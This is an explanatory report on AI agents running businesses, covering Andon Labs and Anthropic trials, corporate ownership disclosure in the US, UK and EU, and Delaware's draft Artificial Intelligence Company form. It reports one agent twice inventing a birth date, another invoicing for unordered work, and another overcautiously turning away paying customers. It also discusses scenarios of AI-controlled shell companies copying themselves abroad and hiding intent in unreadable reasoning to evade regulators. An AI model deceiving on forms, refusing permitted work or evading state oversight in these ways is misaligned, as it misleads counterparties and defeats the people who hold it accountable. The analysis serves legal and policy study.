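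| Model | Sales across five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 1 | $256 |

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, all 15 businesses lost money, a total of $2,742 before the cost of running the models. Astra came first mainly because it spent so little. It even turned away paying customers because it read a rule about delivery within 24 hours too literally.

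Fable was the only agent that sold steadily. It earned $697.91, mostly from energy reports for building permits and same-day funeral programs, but spent more than that on advertising. About 1.7 percent of the people who clicked on its ads bought something, compared with roughly 4 percent for a typical human-run business. Fable's rate was much better than the Bottleneck agents' zero, although the businesses, budgets and rules were different. With a few more months, an agent like Fable might find a product whose sales cover its advertising.

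The trial's most relevant finding is that the agents handled sign-up forms differently. Astra would not accept websites' terms of service on behalf of a business, and Fable refused to enter a false birth date, which it called "a false statement about identity". Neon twice made up a birth date, and it completed tasks that the other two had passed to a person. Faisal writes that the rules allowed no human help, but also that Astra filed 21 requests for it.

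Software has no birth date, so it can't honestly enter one for itself on a form. A company run by Fable would have to find a real person who agreed to let it use their details. A company run by Neon would get through the form faster but risk losing the account if anyone checked. A more capable model would still have this problem, and a more honest model may need human representatives more often than a less honest one.

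### Which tasks would still need a person?

Many of the failures in these trials came from a lack of competence. Claudius gave away stock, Luna forgot its policy and Mona bought eggs it couldn't cook. Better models and tools have already reduced such mistakes in the vending business, and there is no obvious reason they wouldn't do the same in a shop. But Petersson told Fortune that the agents do best in simple operations, and that cafés and shops are messier because they involve contractors, staff and city regulators.

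Andon Labs and Anthropic chose to leave other tasks to people. No general rule of US law required a human to approve Luna's purchases or review its decision to dismiss someone. An AI-controlled company could drop these checks, but it would then bear the consequences of mistakes that a person might have caught.

Physical work also needs people for now, but Luna and Mona managed to hire them. The law requires a company to name a manager to its bank, so even a smarter model would have to find someone for that role. In these trials, the labs avoided the problem by supplying accounts themselves.

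More trials are likely. In September 2026 Andon Labs opened Pion, the platform that runs its businesses, to outside users through a waiting list. According to technews, the company accepts that large numbers of neglected autonomous businesses could cause more accidents, and it wants strong automatic monitoring in place first.

The table shows who was responsible for each business. Where the labs have not published this, the entry is an inference from who set up the business and from the rule that a program's user bears the consequences of what the program does.

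| Business | Opened the account | Signed | Met people | Bore liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend | Probably Anthropic or Andon Labs | Staff approved purchases in phase two | Staff who restocked the shop | Probably Anthropic and Andon Labs |
| Andon Market | Probably Andon Labs | Andon Labs signed the lease | The clerks Luna hired | Andon Labs, as tenant and employer |
| Stockholm café | Probably Andon Labs | Andon Labs signed the lease | Baristas | Probably Andon Labs |
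| Bottleneck Labs, one agent | The lab | The agent, for online services | Nobody in person, but a forum's founder posted for it | Probably the lab |
| Bottleneck Labs, seven agents | The lab | The agents, for online services | Nobody | Probably the lab |
| Andon Labs' 15 online businesses | Andon Labs | The agents, with some human help | Probably nobody | Probably Andon Labs |

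## Could the state find out that no human is in control, and act on it?

A US state probably wouldn't learn from its own records that software controls a company, because it doesn't ask who controls companies. Britain and the European Union ask for more, but their checks mostly confirm that the people a company names are real. An investigator might still find out in another way. The state would find it harder to act, because few places forbid software from controlling a company and the company can move its registration elsewhere.

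### What Delaware asked in 2018

LoPucki reviewed all of Delaware's requirements for corporations and found none that would reliably lead to whoever was in control. The founding document names an incorporator, the person or firm that files the papers. One formation company, Harvard Business Services, named itself as incorporator for all its clients. The document also names a registered agent, which may act for thousands of companies. The corporation must give that agent a human contact, but the contact can be an employee who forwards the mail to an anonymous address. Delaware law doesn't require any of these people to know who controls the company.

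Even the annual tax report may not reveal that a company has no human director. The report must list at least one director, who has to be human, and someone signs it under penalty of perjury. LoPucki filed the 2016 report online for BA 230 Corporation, which he had formed without a board, and named no director. Delaware accepted his payment, and in August 2017 the state's website still listed the company as in good standing.

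Most of the eight foreign jurisdictions he surveyed also recorded owners' names. But an owner can be another company, whose owners may be companies in two more countries, and a state using these records can't trace ownership past the first jurisdiction that doesn't keep them.

LoPucki's best evidence of how easily people could hide comes from the researcher J.C. Sharman. Sharman and his colleagues sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 formation firms in 181 countries. Almost half the firms did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for no identity documents. In an earlier test, Sharman bought a Nevada corporation with a nominee director and nominee shareholders. His name did not appear in its founding papers. One of the five largest US banks opened an account for it based on a scanned driver's license with an old address. This happened before the 2018 bank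 rules, and Sharman had a real license to scan, which a program doesn't.

LoPucki proposes making every company name its beneficial owners. An AI-controlled company would then have to admit that an AI controlled it or name someone falsely, and investigators could ask whether the named person plausibly ran it. He cites *The Puppet Masters*, a 2011 study of how corrupt officials hide money, which found that amateur front men usually confess when the police come. But if the law counts a manager with real duties as a beneficial owner, the company can truthfully name one without admitting that an AI controls it.

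### The US register no longer covers US companies

LoPucki thought Congress was unlikely to require even this, and cited an estimate that gave an earlier version of the bill a 1 percent chance of passing. But Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021, and from 2024 most small companies had to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN. A beneficial owner is anyone who owns at least 25 percent of a business or exerts "substantial control" over it, according to Reuters' *Trump administration finalizes ownership reporting exemption for US firms* (2026).

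FinCEN exempted US companies from the requirement in March 2025 and made the exemption permanent in August 2026. It also announced that it would delete the information US persons had already reported. Northfield is a US company, so it has nothing to file.

Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* explains that the duty to report beneficial owners now covers only certain companies formed abroad that register to do business in a US state. Those companies don't have to report beneficial owners who are US persons. A Cayman company controlled by software, with an American general manager, would therefore probably have no one to report.

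The original rule would not have exposed Northfield either. It treated senior officers as having substantial control, so Northfield could have reported Owen Price, its general manager, as it would to a bank. Investigators would at least have had his name and address.

The exemption is "not necessarily" the end of the Act for domestic companies, according to Butler Snow's *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act*. Congress has not repealed the Act, so a later administration could bring back the reporting requirement, but it would have to collect the deleted information again.

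### Britain and the European Union

Since November 18, 2025, Britain's company registry, Companies House, has required new directors to prove their identity. Existing directors had to do the same over the next year. The rule also covers people with significant control, which usually means they hold more than 25 percent of the shares or votes, or can appoint most of the board. Each person shows a passport or similar document, online or through an authorized firm, and receives a personal code to use in filings.

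Suppose Northfield forms a British subsidiary and makes Price its director. He passes the identity check because he is who he says he is. A nominee who signed whatever the program sent would pass too. The subsidiary must also look for a human controller. Because Northfield is an American LLC, under British rules that generally means looking for anyone with a majority stake in Northfield. Nobody has one, so the subsidiary could probably file the standard statement that it has no registrable controller.

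The check makes it much harder to use an invented director, and should make it easier to notice that the same person is a director of 4,000 companies.

EU countries have kept registers of beneficial owners since the late 2010s. In 2022 the EU's highest court struck down the rule that opened them to the general public, so journalists and campaigners now have to show a legitimate interest to see them. Under the anti-money-laundering regulation that applies from July 2027, a company that can't identify a beneficial owner will have to report this to the register, explain why, and name all its senior managers. Registrars will be able to carry out checks, including at the company's premises.

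The explanation is the hardest part for an AI-controlled company. "No individual owns 25 percent" would be true but incomplete, because the regulation also covers control by other means. A full explanation would have to identify who or what makes the decisions.

| Register | Whom the company must name | What an AI-controlled company could truthfully file |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware | An incorporator and a registered agent, plus a director each year if it is a corporation | A formation firm and a hired director |
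| US federal, company formed in the US | Nobody | Nothing |
| US federal, company formed abroad | Foreign individuals who own 25 percent or have substantial control | No names, if its only such person is a US manager |
| United Kingdom | Directors and people with significant control | A real director, and probably a statement that it has no registrable controller |
| European Union, from July 2027 | Beneficial owners, or all senior managers if there are none | Its managers, and a reason why it has no beneficial owner |

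None of these rules requires a company to say whether software controls it. They define a beneficial owner or controller as a human being and require that person's name. The international definition that LoPucki quotes is based on the assumption that there is a human at the end of every chain of companies. Adding a question about software would be easy, and prosecutors could bring charges over a false answer, but a company willing to lie would still get past the question.

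### Public companies

US securities law requires more than the company registers do. LoPucki concludes that software could secretly control a listed company only through securities fraud, by installing human nominees who falsely claimed to control the votes.

A company that reported its stake honestly would break no disclosure rule, but it would publicly reveal a controlling shareholder with no human behind it. A corporate filer must name its directors, its executive officers and whoever controls it on Schedule 13D, the form for investors who may seek control. The company could avoid the form by holding 5 percent or less, but a stake that small rarely gives control.

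### Would finding out be enough?

Suppose a former employee tells Delaware's attorney general that a program runs Northfield. If nobody has lied on a form, it isn't clear that anyone has broken the law. LoPucki therefore treats disclosure as only one of four necessary changes. The others are direct regulation of how people program advanced AI, a ban on algorithmic control of companies, and automated cooperation between countries to trace money in real time.

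He doubts that legislatures will act, because governments compete to sell company registrations. In the mid-2000s, registrations brought in more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue, and a state that banned AI-controlled companies would lose business to states that didn't. AI-controlled companies might also join the debate, since US corporations have a constitutional right to spend money on politics and can often hide who is paying. Congress did eventually pass the disclosure law he had thought very unlikely, but what has happened to it since fits his argument fairly well.

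*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that an AI-run corporation already has an off-switch, because governments can dissolve the companies they create. But LoPucki notes that within the United States, only the state that formed a company can dissolve it. Other states can seize its property within their borders or refuse it permission to do business there. Dissolution also leaves the program itself intact.

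*Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating* (2026) proposes an identity system that would treat any chain of control as dormant if it ends in no accountable human, whether it runs through shell companies or machines. A regulator would have to prove only that no accountable person was in charge, not that a program was. A hired figurehead could still defeat the test unless someone checked what he actually did.

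A California law has also made it easier to hold AI-controlled companies liable. Since January 1, 2026, AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own, Markovic reports. Neither Northfield nor a founder who had written the program and then left could use that defense. The injured person would still have to prove the rest of the case.

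### Moving out of reach

LoPucki's main reason for thinking that bans would fail is that companies can leave. An AI-controlled company has three things to move:

- **The software** can run on a foreign server within minutes, with encrypted backups in several countries.
- **The assets** vary. Money moves easily, but a warehouse doesn't move at all.
- **The legal seat**, meaning the place of registration, can change while everything physical stays put.

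The legal seat matters most to his argument because it determines who may form a company, what it must disclose and whether a human must take part in running it. A company can move its seat by selling its assets to a new company abroad and dissolving, or by merging into a foreign one. Many places also let a company convert, so that it remains the same legal entity under a different country's law. Delaware and Nevada let a foreign company exist under their law while keeping its original registration, so it would already be established elsewhere if its home country turned hostile.

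Six of the eight foreign jurisdictions in LoPucki's survey let companies both move in and move out by at least one route. Japan and China allowed neither. The British results are out of date because the European rules on cross-border mergers stopped applying there at the end of 2020.

Some places apply parts of their own company law to foreign companies based there. LoPucki thinks these laws would hardly hinder an AI-controlled company. California's rules on shareholder meetings and the election of directors, for example, do little to constrain a company whose shareholders and directors only follow instructions. He also cites the 1999 *Centros* case, in which the EU's highest court held that Denmark could not refuse to register a branch of a British company that did no business in Britain. He thinks a treaty probably gives Delaware companies similar rights in Germany.

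This argument is strong on disclosure and dissolution but weaker on almost everything else. If Northfield became a Cayman company, Delaware could no longer dissolve it. But its warehouse would stay in the same place, as would Dunmore, the customer suing it for breaking a storage contract. LoPucki accepts that a government can seize whatever remains on its territory. Debts normally follow a company through a merger or conversion, and courts can undo a transfer meant to cheat creditors. A new company would also have to answer a new bank's questions. An online business that holds its money in bitcoin could escape much more easily than one with physical equipment.

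An AI-controlled company that moved abroad to escape enforcement would still need humans in some countries that welcome AI-run companies. Argentina's 2026 bill, for example, would require a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability, according to *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Copying instead of moving

A company that has already copied itself into other jurisdictions doesn't need to flee a ban. LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions that are each 90 percent likely to ban AI-controlled companies. With a copy in each, one copy should survive on average. If the ten decisions are independent, the chance that at least one copy survives is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. With 30 jurisdictions, it would be about 96 percent. Real bans would not be independent, because countries imitate one another and follow common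 standards, so the chance of survival could be much lower.

In late 2026, Hoel and Aguirre centered their argument on copying. They call AI-controlled companies machine corporations, or "M-corps". Markovic describes their scenario, in which thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or Europe. The islands already allow decentralized autonomous organizations, which are run partly or wholly by code on a blockchain. When regulators pursue one M-corp, the group immediately files court challenges, moves any assets the regulators could reach to sister companies, and forms new companies to hold them.

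Hoel and Aguirre argue that an M-corp can break a rule whenever the expected profit exceeds the expected fine. Suppose a violation would earn $100,000 and carries a one-in-five chance of a $400,000 fine. The expected fine is $80,000, less than the violation would earn. A human owner would face the same expected fine plus, for some violations, a chance of prison. Raising the fine to $1 million would make no difference if the state could seize only $150,000 from the company, because its expected loss would be at most a fifth of that, or $30,000. A group of copies could keep the amount the state could seize from each one small by moving money between them.

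Hoel and Aguirre also expect prosecutors to struggle to find evidence of intent, which might lie in millions or billions of reasoning logs. Some developers are training models to reason in formats that people find harder to read. Hoel and Aguirre want to ban reasoning that people can't read and require every company to have at least one identifiable human with real control over it. They admit they haven't worked out how to stop people from taking money to act as that human, a problem that already exists with nominee directors.

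Registration alone may be enough for a new company to hold bitcoin or file a lawsuit, though the lawsuit needs a lawyer. To trade normally in the United States, each copy also needs a tax number, a bank account and a human to name on both applications, so a new company is less useful at first than the scenario assumes. A bank that sees 50 new companies with the same manager and no owners has an obvious reason to ask questions. Employees who knowingly help a company commit a crime can also go to prison, so the claim that nobody could is too broad.

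### Is this worse than a human-run shell company?

All of LoPucki's evidence on hidden control comes from companies that humans control. Boing Boing's *What happens if you give an AI control over a corporation?*, a reply to his paper, objects that corporations already behave much as he fears AI would, and that governments seem unwilling to punish the people who run them. If that is right, putting software in charge would change little.

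Bayern (2021), in *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of ‘Autonomous Organizations’*, is more hopeful about autonomous companies, which he sees as a way to connect software to the law. But he agrees with LoPucki that regulators would find them very hard to prevent, and notes that Vermont and Wyoming have passed laws that come close to protecting them. In a passage LoPucki quotes, Bayern argues that software can already do nearly as much with "a single willing collaborator". He also gives the example of a colleague whose pay rise came from a bulk computer process and was binding, although possibly no human knew the figure.

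Arbel and colleagues expect companies to make AI easier to trace, because a single company could represent many AI agents and give victims somebody to sue. But their proposal relies on human owners, which an AI-controlled company lacks.

LoPucki argues that removing the human makes a company more ruthless, harder to deter and easier to copy. His case on ruthlessness is the weakest of the three. He assumed that software would have no sympathy for people unless someone programmed it in, but developers now train models to follow rules of conduct, with mixed results. In the trials described earlier, one model invoiced people for work they hadn't ordered, while another refused to enter a false birth date. A founder could choose a model to suit either a ruthless company or a scrupulous one, and many human owners are already ruthless.

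Legal penalties are less of a deterrent when no human is in control. If a human runs a company through a front man, the police can pressure the front man to reveal who gives him orders, then arrest that person. The front man for an AI-controlled company can only point them to a program. *Law at the Speed of AI* makes the general point that legal penalties work on companies because they eventually hurt the humans in control. The difference is smaller in practice, since the human behind a shell company may live in a country that won't extradite him.

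AI probably adds most by making shell companies easy to copy. Criminals already use large networks of them, but they need people they trust to run them, and any of those people might inform on them or steal. Software could run thousands of shell companies at little extra cost and without such partners. It would still need people to front the companies that needed bank accounts, and each of those people could inform on it. The state would have the most trouble with a network that dealt only online and in bitcoin, because it would need far fewer people.

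## Would a separate legal form make AI-run companies recognisable?

A separate legal form would make the companies that adopted it easy to recognize, but would do little to expose a company trying to look human-run. Delaware has drafted such a form, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), in which an AI agent would be the manager. An AIC would be AI-run rather than AI-controlled, because its owner could retrain the software, switch it off or dissolve the company. Northfield, which has no owner, could remain an ordinary LLC.

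The Delaware Department of State's *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative* (2025) announced plans for a regulatory sandbox, a program in which firms test something new under supervision while the state relaxes some rules. Government Technology reports that the state's AI commission chose corporate governance as the first subject because so many corporations are incorporated in Delaware. A subcommittee under Patrick Callahan then worked on the framework alongside a group formed by the Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez (Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission, 2025).

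The result is the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a 36-page draft dated June 2, 2026. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, reports that nobody had introduced it by November 19. A state representative told Spotlight Delaware that the legislature would not consider it until 2027. Because the draft imposes a tax, it needs the votes of three-fifths of each house's members.

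### What would an outsider see?

Suppose a Delaware software firm called Fernhill LLC wants an AI agent to run a storage business. Under the draft, the new company's name must contain "Artificial Intelligence Company", "A.I.C." or "AIC", so Fernhill could call it Fernhill Storage AIC but not Fernhill Storage.

Fernhill would then file a certificate of formation. This must give the company's name, its owner (the "member"), its registered office and registered agent, and a reasonably detailed statement of its purpose. It must also state that an AI agent manages the company and conducts its business. The state has to keep the certificate as a public record, so a customer could learn from a quick search that an AI runs Fernhill, which a search of the register would not reveal about Northfield.

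Under the draft, everyone who deals with an AIC is deemed to know what is in its filings, even if they never looked. If an importer rented space from Fernhill Storage and later claimed not to have realized that software ran the company, that argument would probably fail.

Section 8008 also requires the AIC to make disclosures before it interacts with a customer or supplier. It must give its registration number and its owner's name and contact details, and say when the test will end and where to complain. It must explain that the state has authorized the test but does not endorse it, that the owner has some protection from liability, and that any dispute goes to Delaware's Court of Chancery.

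Nothing on that list plainly states that an AI manages the company. The customer would have to infer it from the name, or from being told that Delaware has authorized the "innovation", which the draft defines as the use of an AI agent to conduct business in a novel way. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, write that customers will "know they are dealing with a temporary, autonomous entity", but the required disclosures make it much clearer that the company is temporary than that it is autonomous. The committee that runs the sandbox could easily fix this, because it is allowed to require extra disclosures.

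### Could an AIC serve ordinary customers?

A separate legal form would probably not make AI-run companies recognisable during the test. The draft lets a company test its AI agent only with a "counterparty", which it defines as an entity, and its definition of an entity excludes individuals. On a plain reading, Fernhill Storage could rent space to a furniture company but not to a family. Andon Market, the AI-run gift shop in San Francisco, could not operate as an AIC.

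An AIC might also be barred from hiring people directly, because an employment contract is a transaction with an individual. A cautious AIC would therefore get its warehouse workers through a staffing agency.

Other parts of the draft don't fit this reading well. The definition of innovation mentions benefits to "the public at large", and the disclosures must explain how to file a consumer protection complaint with the Attorney General. The drafters may have wanted to keep consumers out of an early experiment, or they may not have noticed how narrow the definition is. The principal drafter, corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, described something much broader to Spotlight Delaware: "Anything that a company can do, the AIC can do as a company."

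If the narrow reading is right, the disclosures would go only to businesses, which can usually look up a company or ask a lawyer. A person buying from an ordinary LLC would get no help working out whether software ran it.

### Which humans would an AIC need?

The draft requires exactly one member and a "member representative", a living human who acts on the member's behalf. The registered agent must have contact details for both and pass lawsuits on to the representative as well as the company. The agent must also be an established business that serves more than 50 entities that are not AICs and keeps a Delaware office, open during business hours, where a human officer or manager is generally present.

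If the AI agent stops working, the member must also choose a replacement within 30 days and run the business in the meantime.

Under Section 81-702, only the member may bring a lawsuit to enforce the AIC's rights. If a customer owed Fernhill Storage $4,000, the AI agent could send reminders, but the member would have to decide whether to sue. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez describe an AIC that can sue "at the agent's direction", which the June 2 draft does not allow. The draft has no similar restriction on defending a lawsuit, so the AI agent could presumably instruct the company's lawyer if the company were sued.

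In most other matters, the draft would give the software a stronger legal position than it has now. The law currently treats a program as only a tool, but the draft makes the manager "an agent of the AIC", so a supplier would know that a program can hold authority to place an order. The software still could not own property or sue for itself, and it would have to document every action in a signed record.

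An AIC might have more trouble satisfying its bank. Federal rules would still require the bank to name a human who helps run the company, but the draft gives the manager's job to software. Fernhill's president would be the obvious choice, since Fernhill can overrule the AI agent. A state law cannot change the federal rule, though, so each bank would have to decide whether naming the president was enough.

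### Does the chain of ownership have to end in a human?

The draft does not guarantee that AI-run companies would be recognisable. A member of an AIC can be an individual or a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or LLC. To enter the sandbox, however, the applicant must be an entity organized under Delaware law and serve as the sole member, so every AIC in the test would start out owned by another entity.

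The drafters ruled out one kind of circular ownership by barring an AIC from being the member of another AIC, but they put no such limit on LLCs. Suppose one program controls two Delaware LLCs that own each other, as LoPucki proposed. One of the LLCs could apply to become the member of an AIC. The certificate would truthfully name that LLC as owner, but no human could overrule the program.

The applicant must swear that it can terminate the AI agent when the test ends or the state revokes its permission. That statement could be true here, since the program controlling the LLC could shut down the program managing the AIC. The member representative wouldn't solve the problem either, because the draft does not require this person to own anything or have power over the software. A hired figurehead could fill the post.

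In practice the committee might well notice. Its members would be the Secretary of State, the Attorney General, the Chief Justice and the chair of the AI commission, or their delegates, among others. The application form must ask for a human contact and the legal history of the applicant's key personnel, and the committee can ask for anything else it wants, including who owns the applicant. It could easily check a few dozen applications by hand.

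The gap would matter more if the AIC moved from the sandbox into ordinary state law, which Patibanda-Sanchez hopes will happen if the test goes well, according to Spotlight Delaware. If the move ended the committee's review, a software-controlled LLC could form an AIC by filing a certificate. The legislature could prevent this by requiring each AIC to name an individual with the right and the ability to overrule its AI agent.

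### What would the software know and intend?

Earlier, Northfield's customer Dunmore struggled to prove fraud because the manager who passed on the company's promise may have believed it. The draft for the Delaware General Assembly would make fraud easier to prove against an AIC. Its Section 81-103 presumes that the AI agent intended whatever it did or told someone else to do, as well as any consequence that an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen.

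If Fernhill Storage promised Dunmore a year's storage and then gave the space to someone else, a court would presume that Fernhill meant to break the contract and leave Dunmore looking for another warehouse. Dunmore would still have to show that the promise was dishonest when the AI agent made it.

The presumption about knowledge is broader, covering any fact that the AI agent "possesses, retains, or can derive" from its structure, abilities and training. It applies to the company as well as the software. A model trained on much of the internet can derive a great many facts. If an obscure safety notice in its training data warned that a certain type of shelving collapses, a court might presume that Fernhill Storage knew, even if the model had never connected the notice with the company's shelves. The draft doesn't specify what evidence would overcome either presumption.

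An AIC's witness would also have an easier time than Northfield's. Asked who decided to end the contract, he could truthfully answer that a program did, and the company's certificate would already have made public that a program runs it.

### Who pays when something goes wrong?

Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that the reason to join the sandbox would be its liability shield. As with an ordinary LLC, the member would not owe the AIC's debts merely because it owned the company. The draft goes further by preventing anyone from holding the member liable solely on the ground that the AIC was its instrument or agent, so long as the AIC was "adequately capitalized" at the time.

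To be adequately capitalized, an AIC must be able to continue in business, have enough capital for the kind of business it does, and pay its debts as they fall due. It must also pass two numerical tests based on a minimum amount that the Secretary of State would set:

- Its total assets must exceed its liabilities plus the minimum.
- Its cash and very safe short-term securities must at least equal the minimum.

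Suppose the minimum is $100,000. Fernhill Storage has debts of $200,000 and assets of $500,000, including $150,000 in the bank. It passes because its assets are more than its debts plus the minimum, which total $300,000, and its bank balance is more than the minimum.

Under the draft, bitcoin would not count toward the cash requirement and stablecoins probably would not either, so an AIC would almost certainly need a bank account. That is stricter than what the governor, Matt Meyer, seemed to promise in April 2026. When the billionaire Mark Cuban posted that a state should let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a stablecoin, Meyer replied "On it!" with a link to the sandbox.

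Despite the shield, the member is liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a willful violation of law, and "willful" includes conduct that the violator should have known was of a prohibited kind. The member is also liable if it let the AIC do business that it knew or should have known was outside the stated purpose. An instruction like "make as much money as you can", which Bottleneck Labs gave its seven AI agents, would hardly count as a reasonably detailed purpose. The shield also does not protect a member from liability for its own conduct, such as carelessly choosing an unsuitable model.

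Andrew Baker, a law professor at UC Berkeley, told the Financial Times that the shield seemed too generous and that its supporters had not justified it well enough, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). But the shield could be much less generous than it looks, because section 81-402 of the draft requires the member to put in more money "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and the next section lets a creditor enforce that duty.

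Suppose the shelving collapses and a court awards an injured visitor $3 million, with no insurance to cover it. Fernhill Storage then has liabilities of $3.2 million, so with the required minimum added it needs assets of more than $3.3 million, but it has $500,000. Read literally, the draft obliges Fernhill to contribute the missing $2.8 million, which would remove almost all the benefit of limited liability. Yet section 81-303 protects the member from the company's debts even "by way of contribution". A court would have to reconcile the two provisions, and a firm would want to know how before deciding whether to join.

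The visitor's chances also depend on who the member is, and Fernhill might own nothing except the AIC. The applicant must prove that it is itself adequately capitalized, but it does so at the start of a test that can last two years.

### The limits of the test

An AIC could pursue any lawful purpose except banking. Applicants could ask for exemptions from particular state rules, but not from criminal or consumer protection law. The agency that enforces a rule could veto an exemption from it. Callahan and another member of the AI committee told Spotlight Delaware that they could not predict which exemptions companies would want.

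Each test could last up to 24 months and the sandbox would run for 30 months, so only companies admitted in the first six months could complete a full-length test. The Secretary of State could suspend a test immediately and order the AIC dissolved on several grounds, including activity harmful to the state's interests. The company could appeal to the committee, but not to a court.

That gives the state far more power over an AIC than it has over an ordinary LLC. It could also put some applicants off.

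### The argument over the draft

In July 2026, Patibanda-Sanchez and John Nay, the founder of Norm Ai, which builds AI for legal and compliance work, made the public case for the AIC. They argue that a ban would fail and that AI-run businesses would move "offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure" if no American state recognized them legally. A recognized legal form would give people harmed by these businesses a company to sue, with money behind it and a log of what it did.

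Callahan made a similar point at a June meeting of his subcommittee, according to Spotlight Delaware. He said Morgan Stanley was giving AI agents access to stock trading platforms, and argued that nobody is clearly accountable when trades by these agents go wrong. Morgan Stanley is a weak example, because a bank is already responsible for what its software does. His argument is stronger for a company with no identifiable owner, but such a company is also the least likely to apply for a separate legal form.

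Nay has a commercial interest in the outcome. According to the article he wrote with Patibanda-Sanchez, Norm Ai leads the public-private partnership that is developing the framework for companies to take part. Norm Ai sells legal AI and could expect business from the program if AICs became common. Spotlight Delaware found it unclear whether any large company or lobbying group had asked for the sandbox.

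Delaware also has a financial interest in the new form. Taxes and fees on the more than 2 million companies registered there bring in over $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez called a new type of company "a huge benefit". An AIC would pay an annual tax of $1,000, so the state would need 20,000 of them to raise its company revenue by 1 percent. The benefit therefore depends on the form becoming permanent and widely used.

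On October 26, James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Meyer asking for documents about the plan. TechSpot reports that he wanted details of safety assessments and industry's involvement, and that he warned his investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. He complained of a "Lack of Transparency" in the title of his news release, which Targeted News Service carried. Meyer's office told reporters it was reviewing the letter.

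Quinn also objects that much of what companies submit to the sandbox, including their applications and reports, would be exempt from Delaware's Freedom of Information Act. Fernhill would have to tell the state what risks its AI agent posed to people who had never dealt with it, but a neighbor of the warehouse could not obtain that disclosure.

The draft partly answers the objection. The certificate of formation would be public, the committee could share records with other agencies, and it would have to publish a final report within six months of the last test. Businesses have ordinary reasons to keep their plans from competitors, but those reasons don't apply to the risks to outsiders, and the state's 2025 announcement had promised a governance structure "ensuring transparency". Publishing a summary of each company's risk statement would answer most of the objection.

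### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a form that would identify AI more thoroughly. Humans would own it and AI agents would run it. Unlike the AIC, it would have to disclose its human owners, and a sale would take effect only once the public register recorded it.

The A-corp is meant to solve two identity problems. Arbel and colleagues call the first "thin" identity, which means connecting everything an AI does with a human who can answer for it. The second is "thick" identity, which means telling one AI agent from another.

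Thin identity would rely on digital signatures. The A-corp has a private key that only its AI manager should hold, and a national register publishes the matching public key. When the manager orders 40 pallets, it signs the order with the private key, and the supplier's computer checks the signature against the register in a fraction of a second. An act legally counts as the A-corp's only if it has a valid signature, and the A-corp cannot disown a signed act by claiming that a stray program acted without permission.

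The manager can also issue limited keys to other programs. One key might allow spending up to $100, and another only reading documents. The register could publish these limits, so an order for $5,000 signed with the $100 key would fail. Investigators could later trace any order through the keys to the company and its owners. The supplier would not normally see the owners' names, just as a shop does not need to know everything a bank knows about a cardholder.

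Websites and banks already use digital signatures, so the technology would almost certainly work. But a signature proves only that someone used the key. A thief who copied the key could bind the company, and a registered owner could still be a nominee for someone else.

Thick identity is harder because AI agents have no bodies and can copy themselves. If a program starts 17 copies, which then consult programs from other companies, it is unclear whether there is one agent, 18 or more. This matters to Arbel and colleagues because they want the law to deter AI directly, and a fine would not do that if it fell on a different AI from the one that broke the rule.

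The A-corp proposal relies on economic pressure, rather than examination of the software, to settle the question. AI agents need money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, and an A-corp would hold both. An AI manager would therefore have reason to share its keys only with programs that pursue the same goals. A-corps whose managers shared keys carelessly would lose their money and fail. Those that survived would behave like single agents with consistent goals, and a fine would fall on the programs that had caused the harm.

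The evidence from AI-run businesses so far is mixed on whether an A-corp would protect its keys. Claudius, the agent in Anthropic's office shop, let an employee talk it into announcing that a staff member was its new chief executive. An A-corp run that way might well have handed over its keys. Such companies would eventually fail, but their creditors would bear some of the losses. Newer models are harder to trick, so the argument that A-corps would protect their keys may work better for them. That argument also assumes the AI wants to stay in business, and a fine would do little to deter an AI that could achieve its goal with a single harmful act.

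### Companies governed by blockchain

Some states, including Wyoming and Tennessee, already have a legal form for companies partly governed by software, called decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs). Members typically vote with digital tokens, and code on a blockchain counts the votes and carries out the result. Arbel and colleagues quote statutory language that describes governance "exercised through a consensus algorithm". They consider the step from these laws to an A-corp "modest", because in both cases secure software does work that human managers used to do.

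Quinn notes that Delaware's proposal stands out from the blockchain laws because it specifically allows AI agents to be managers. This is a larger step because an AI manager decides for itself which customers to accept and what to charge, whereas a program that counts votes or follows fixed rules leaves the judgment to the people who voted or wrote the rules.

Blockchain organizations also have a different aim, since people designed them to work without government and often anonymously. Arbel and colleagues want companies using their form to work with government and be identifiable. They would use the ordinary permission systems of business software instead of blockchain.

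Wyoming's law requires a decentralised autonomous organisation to include "DAO", "LAO" or "DAO LLC" in its name. This label shows that the company has adopted a particular form of governance, but not whether people or programs hold its tokens.

| Form | Status | Sign that software is involved | Owner on record | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Delaware LLC | In force | None | Not public | No |
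| Wyoming DAO | In force | "DAO" or "LAO" in the name | Not necessarily public | No |
| Delaware AIC | Draft | "AIC" in the name and a statement in the certificate | One member, which may be a company | No |
| A-corp | Academic proposal | A digital signature on every action | Human owners | Eventually |

### Would the companies that want to hide choose the label?

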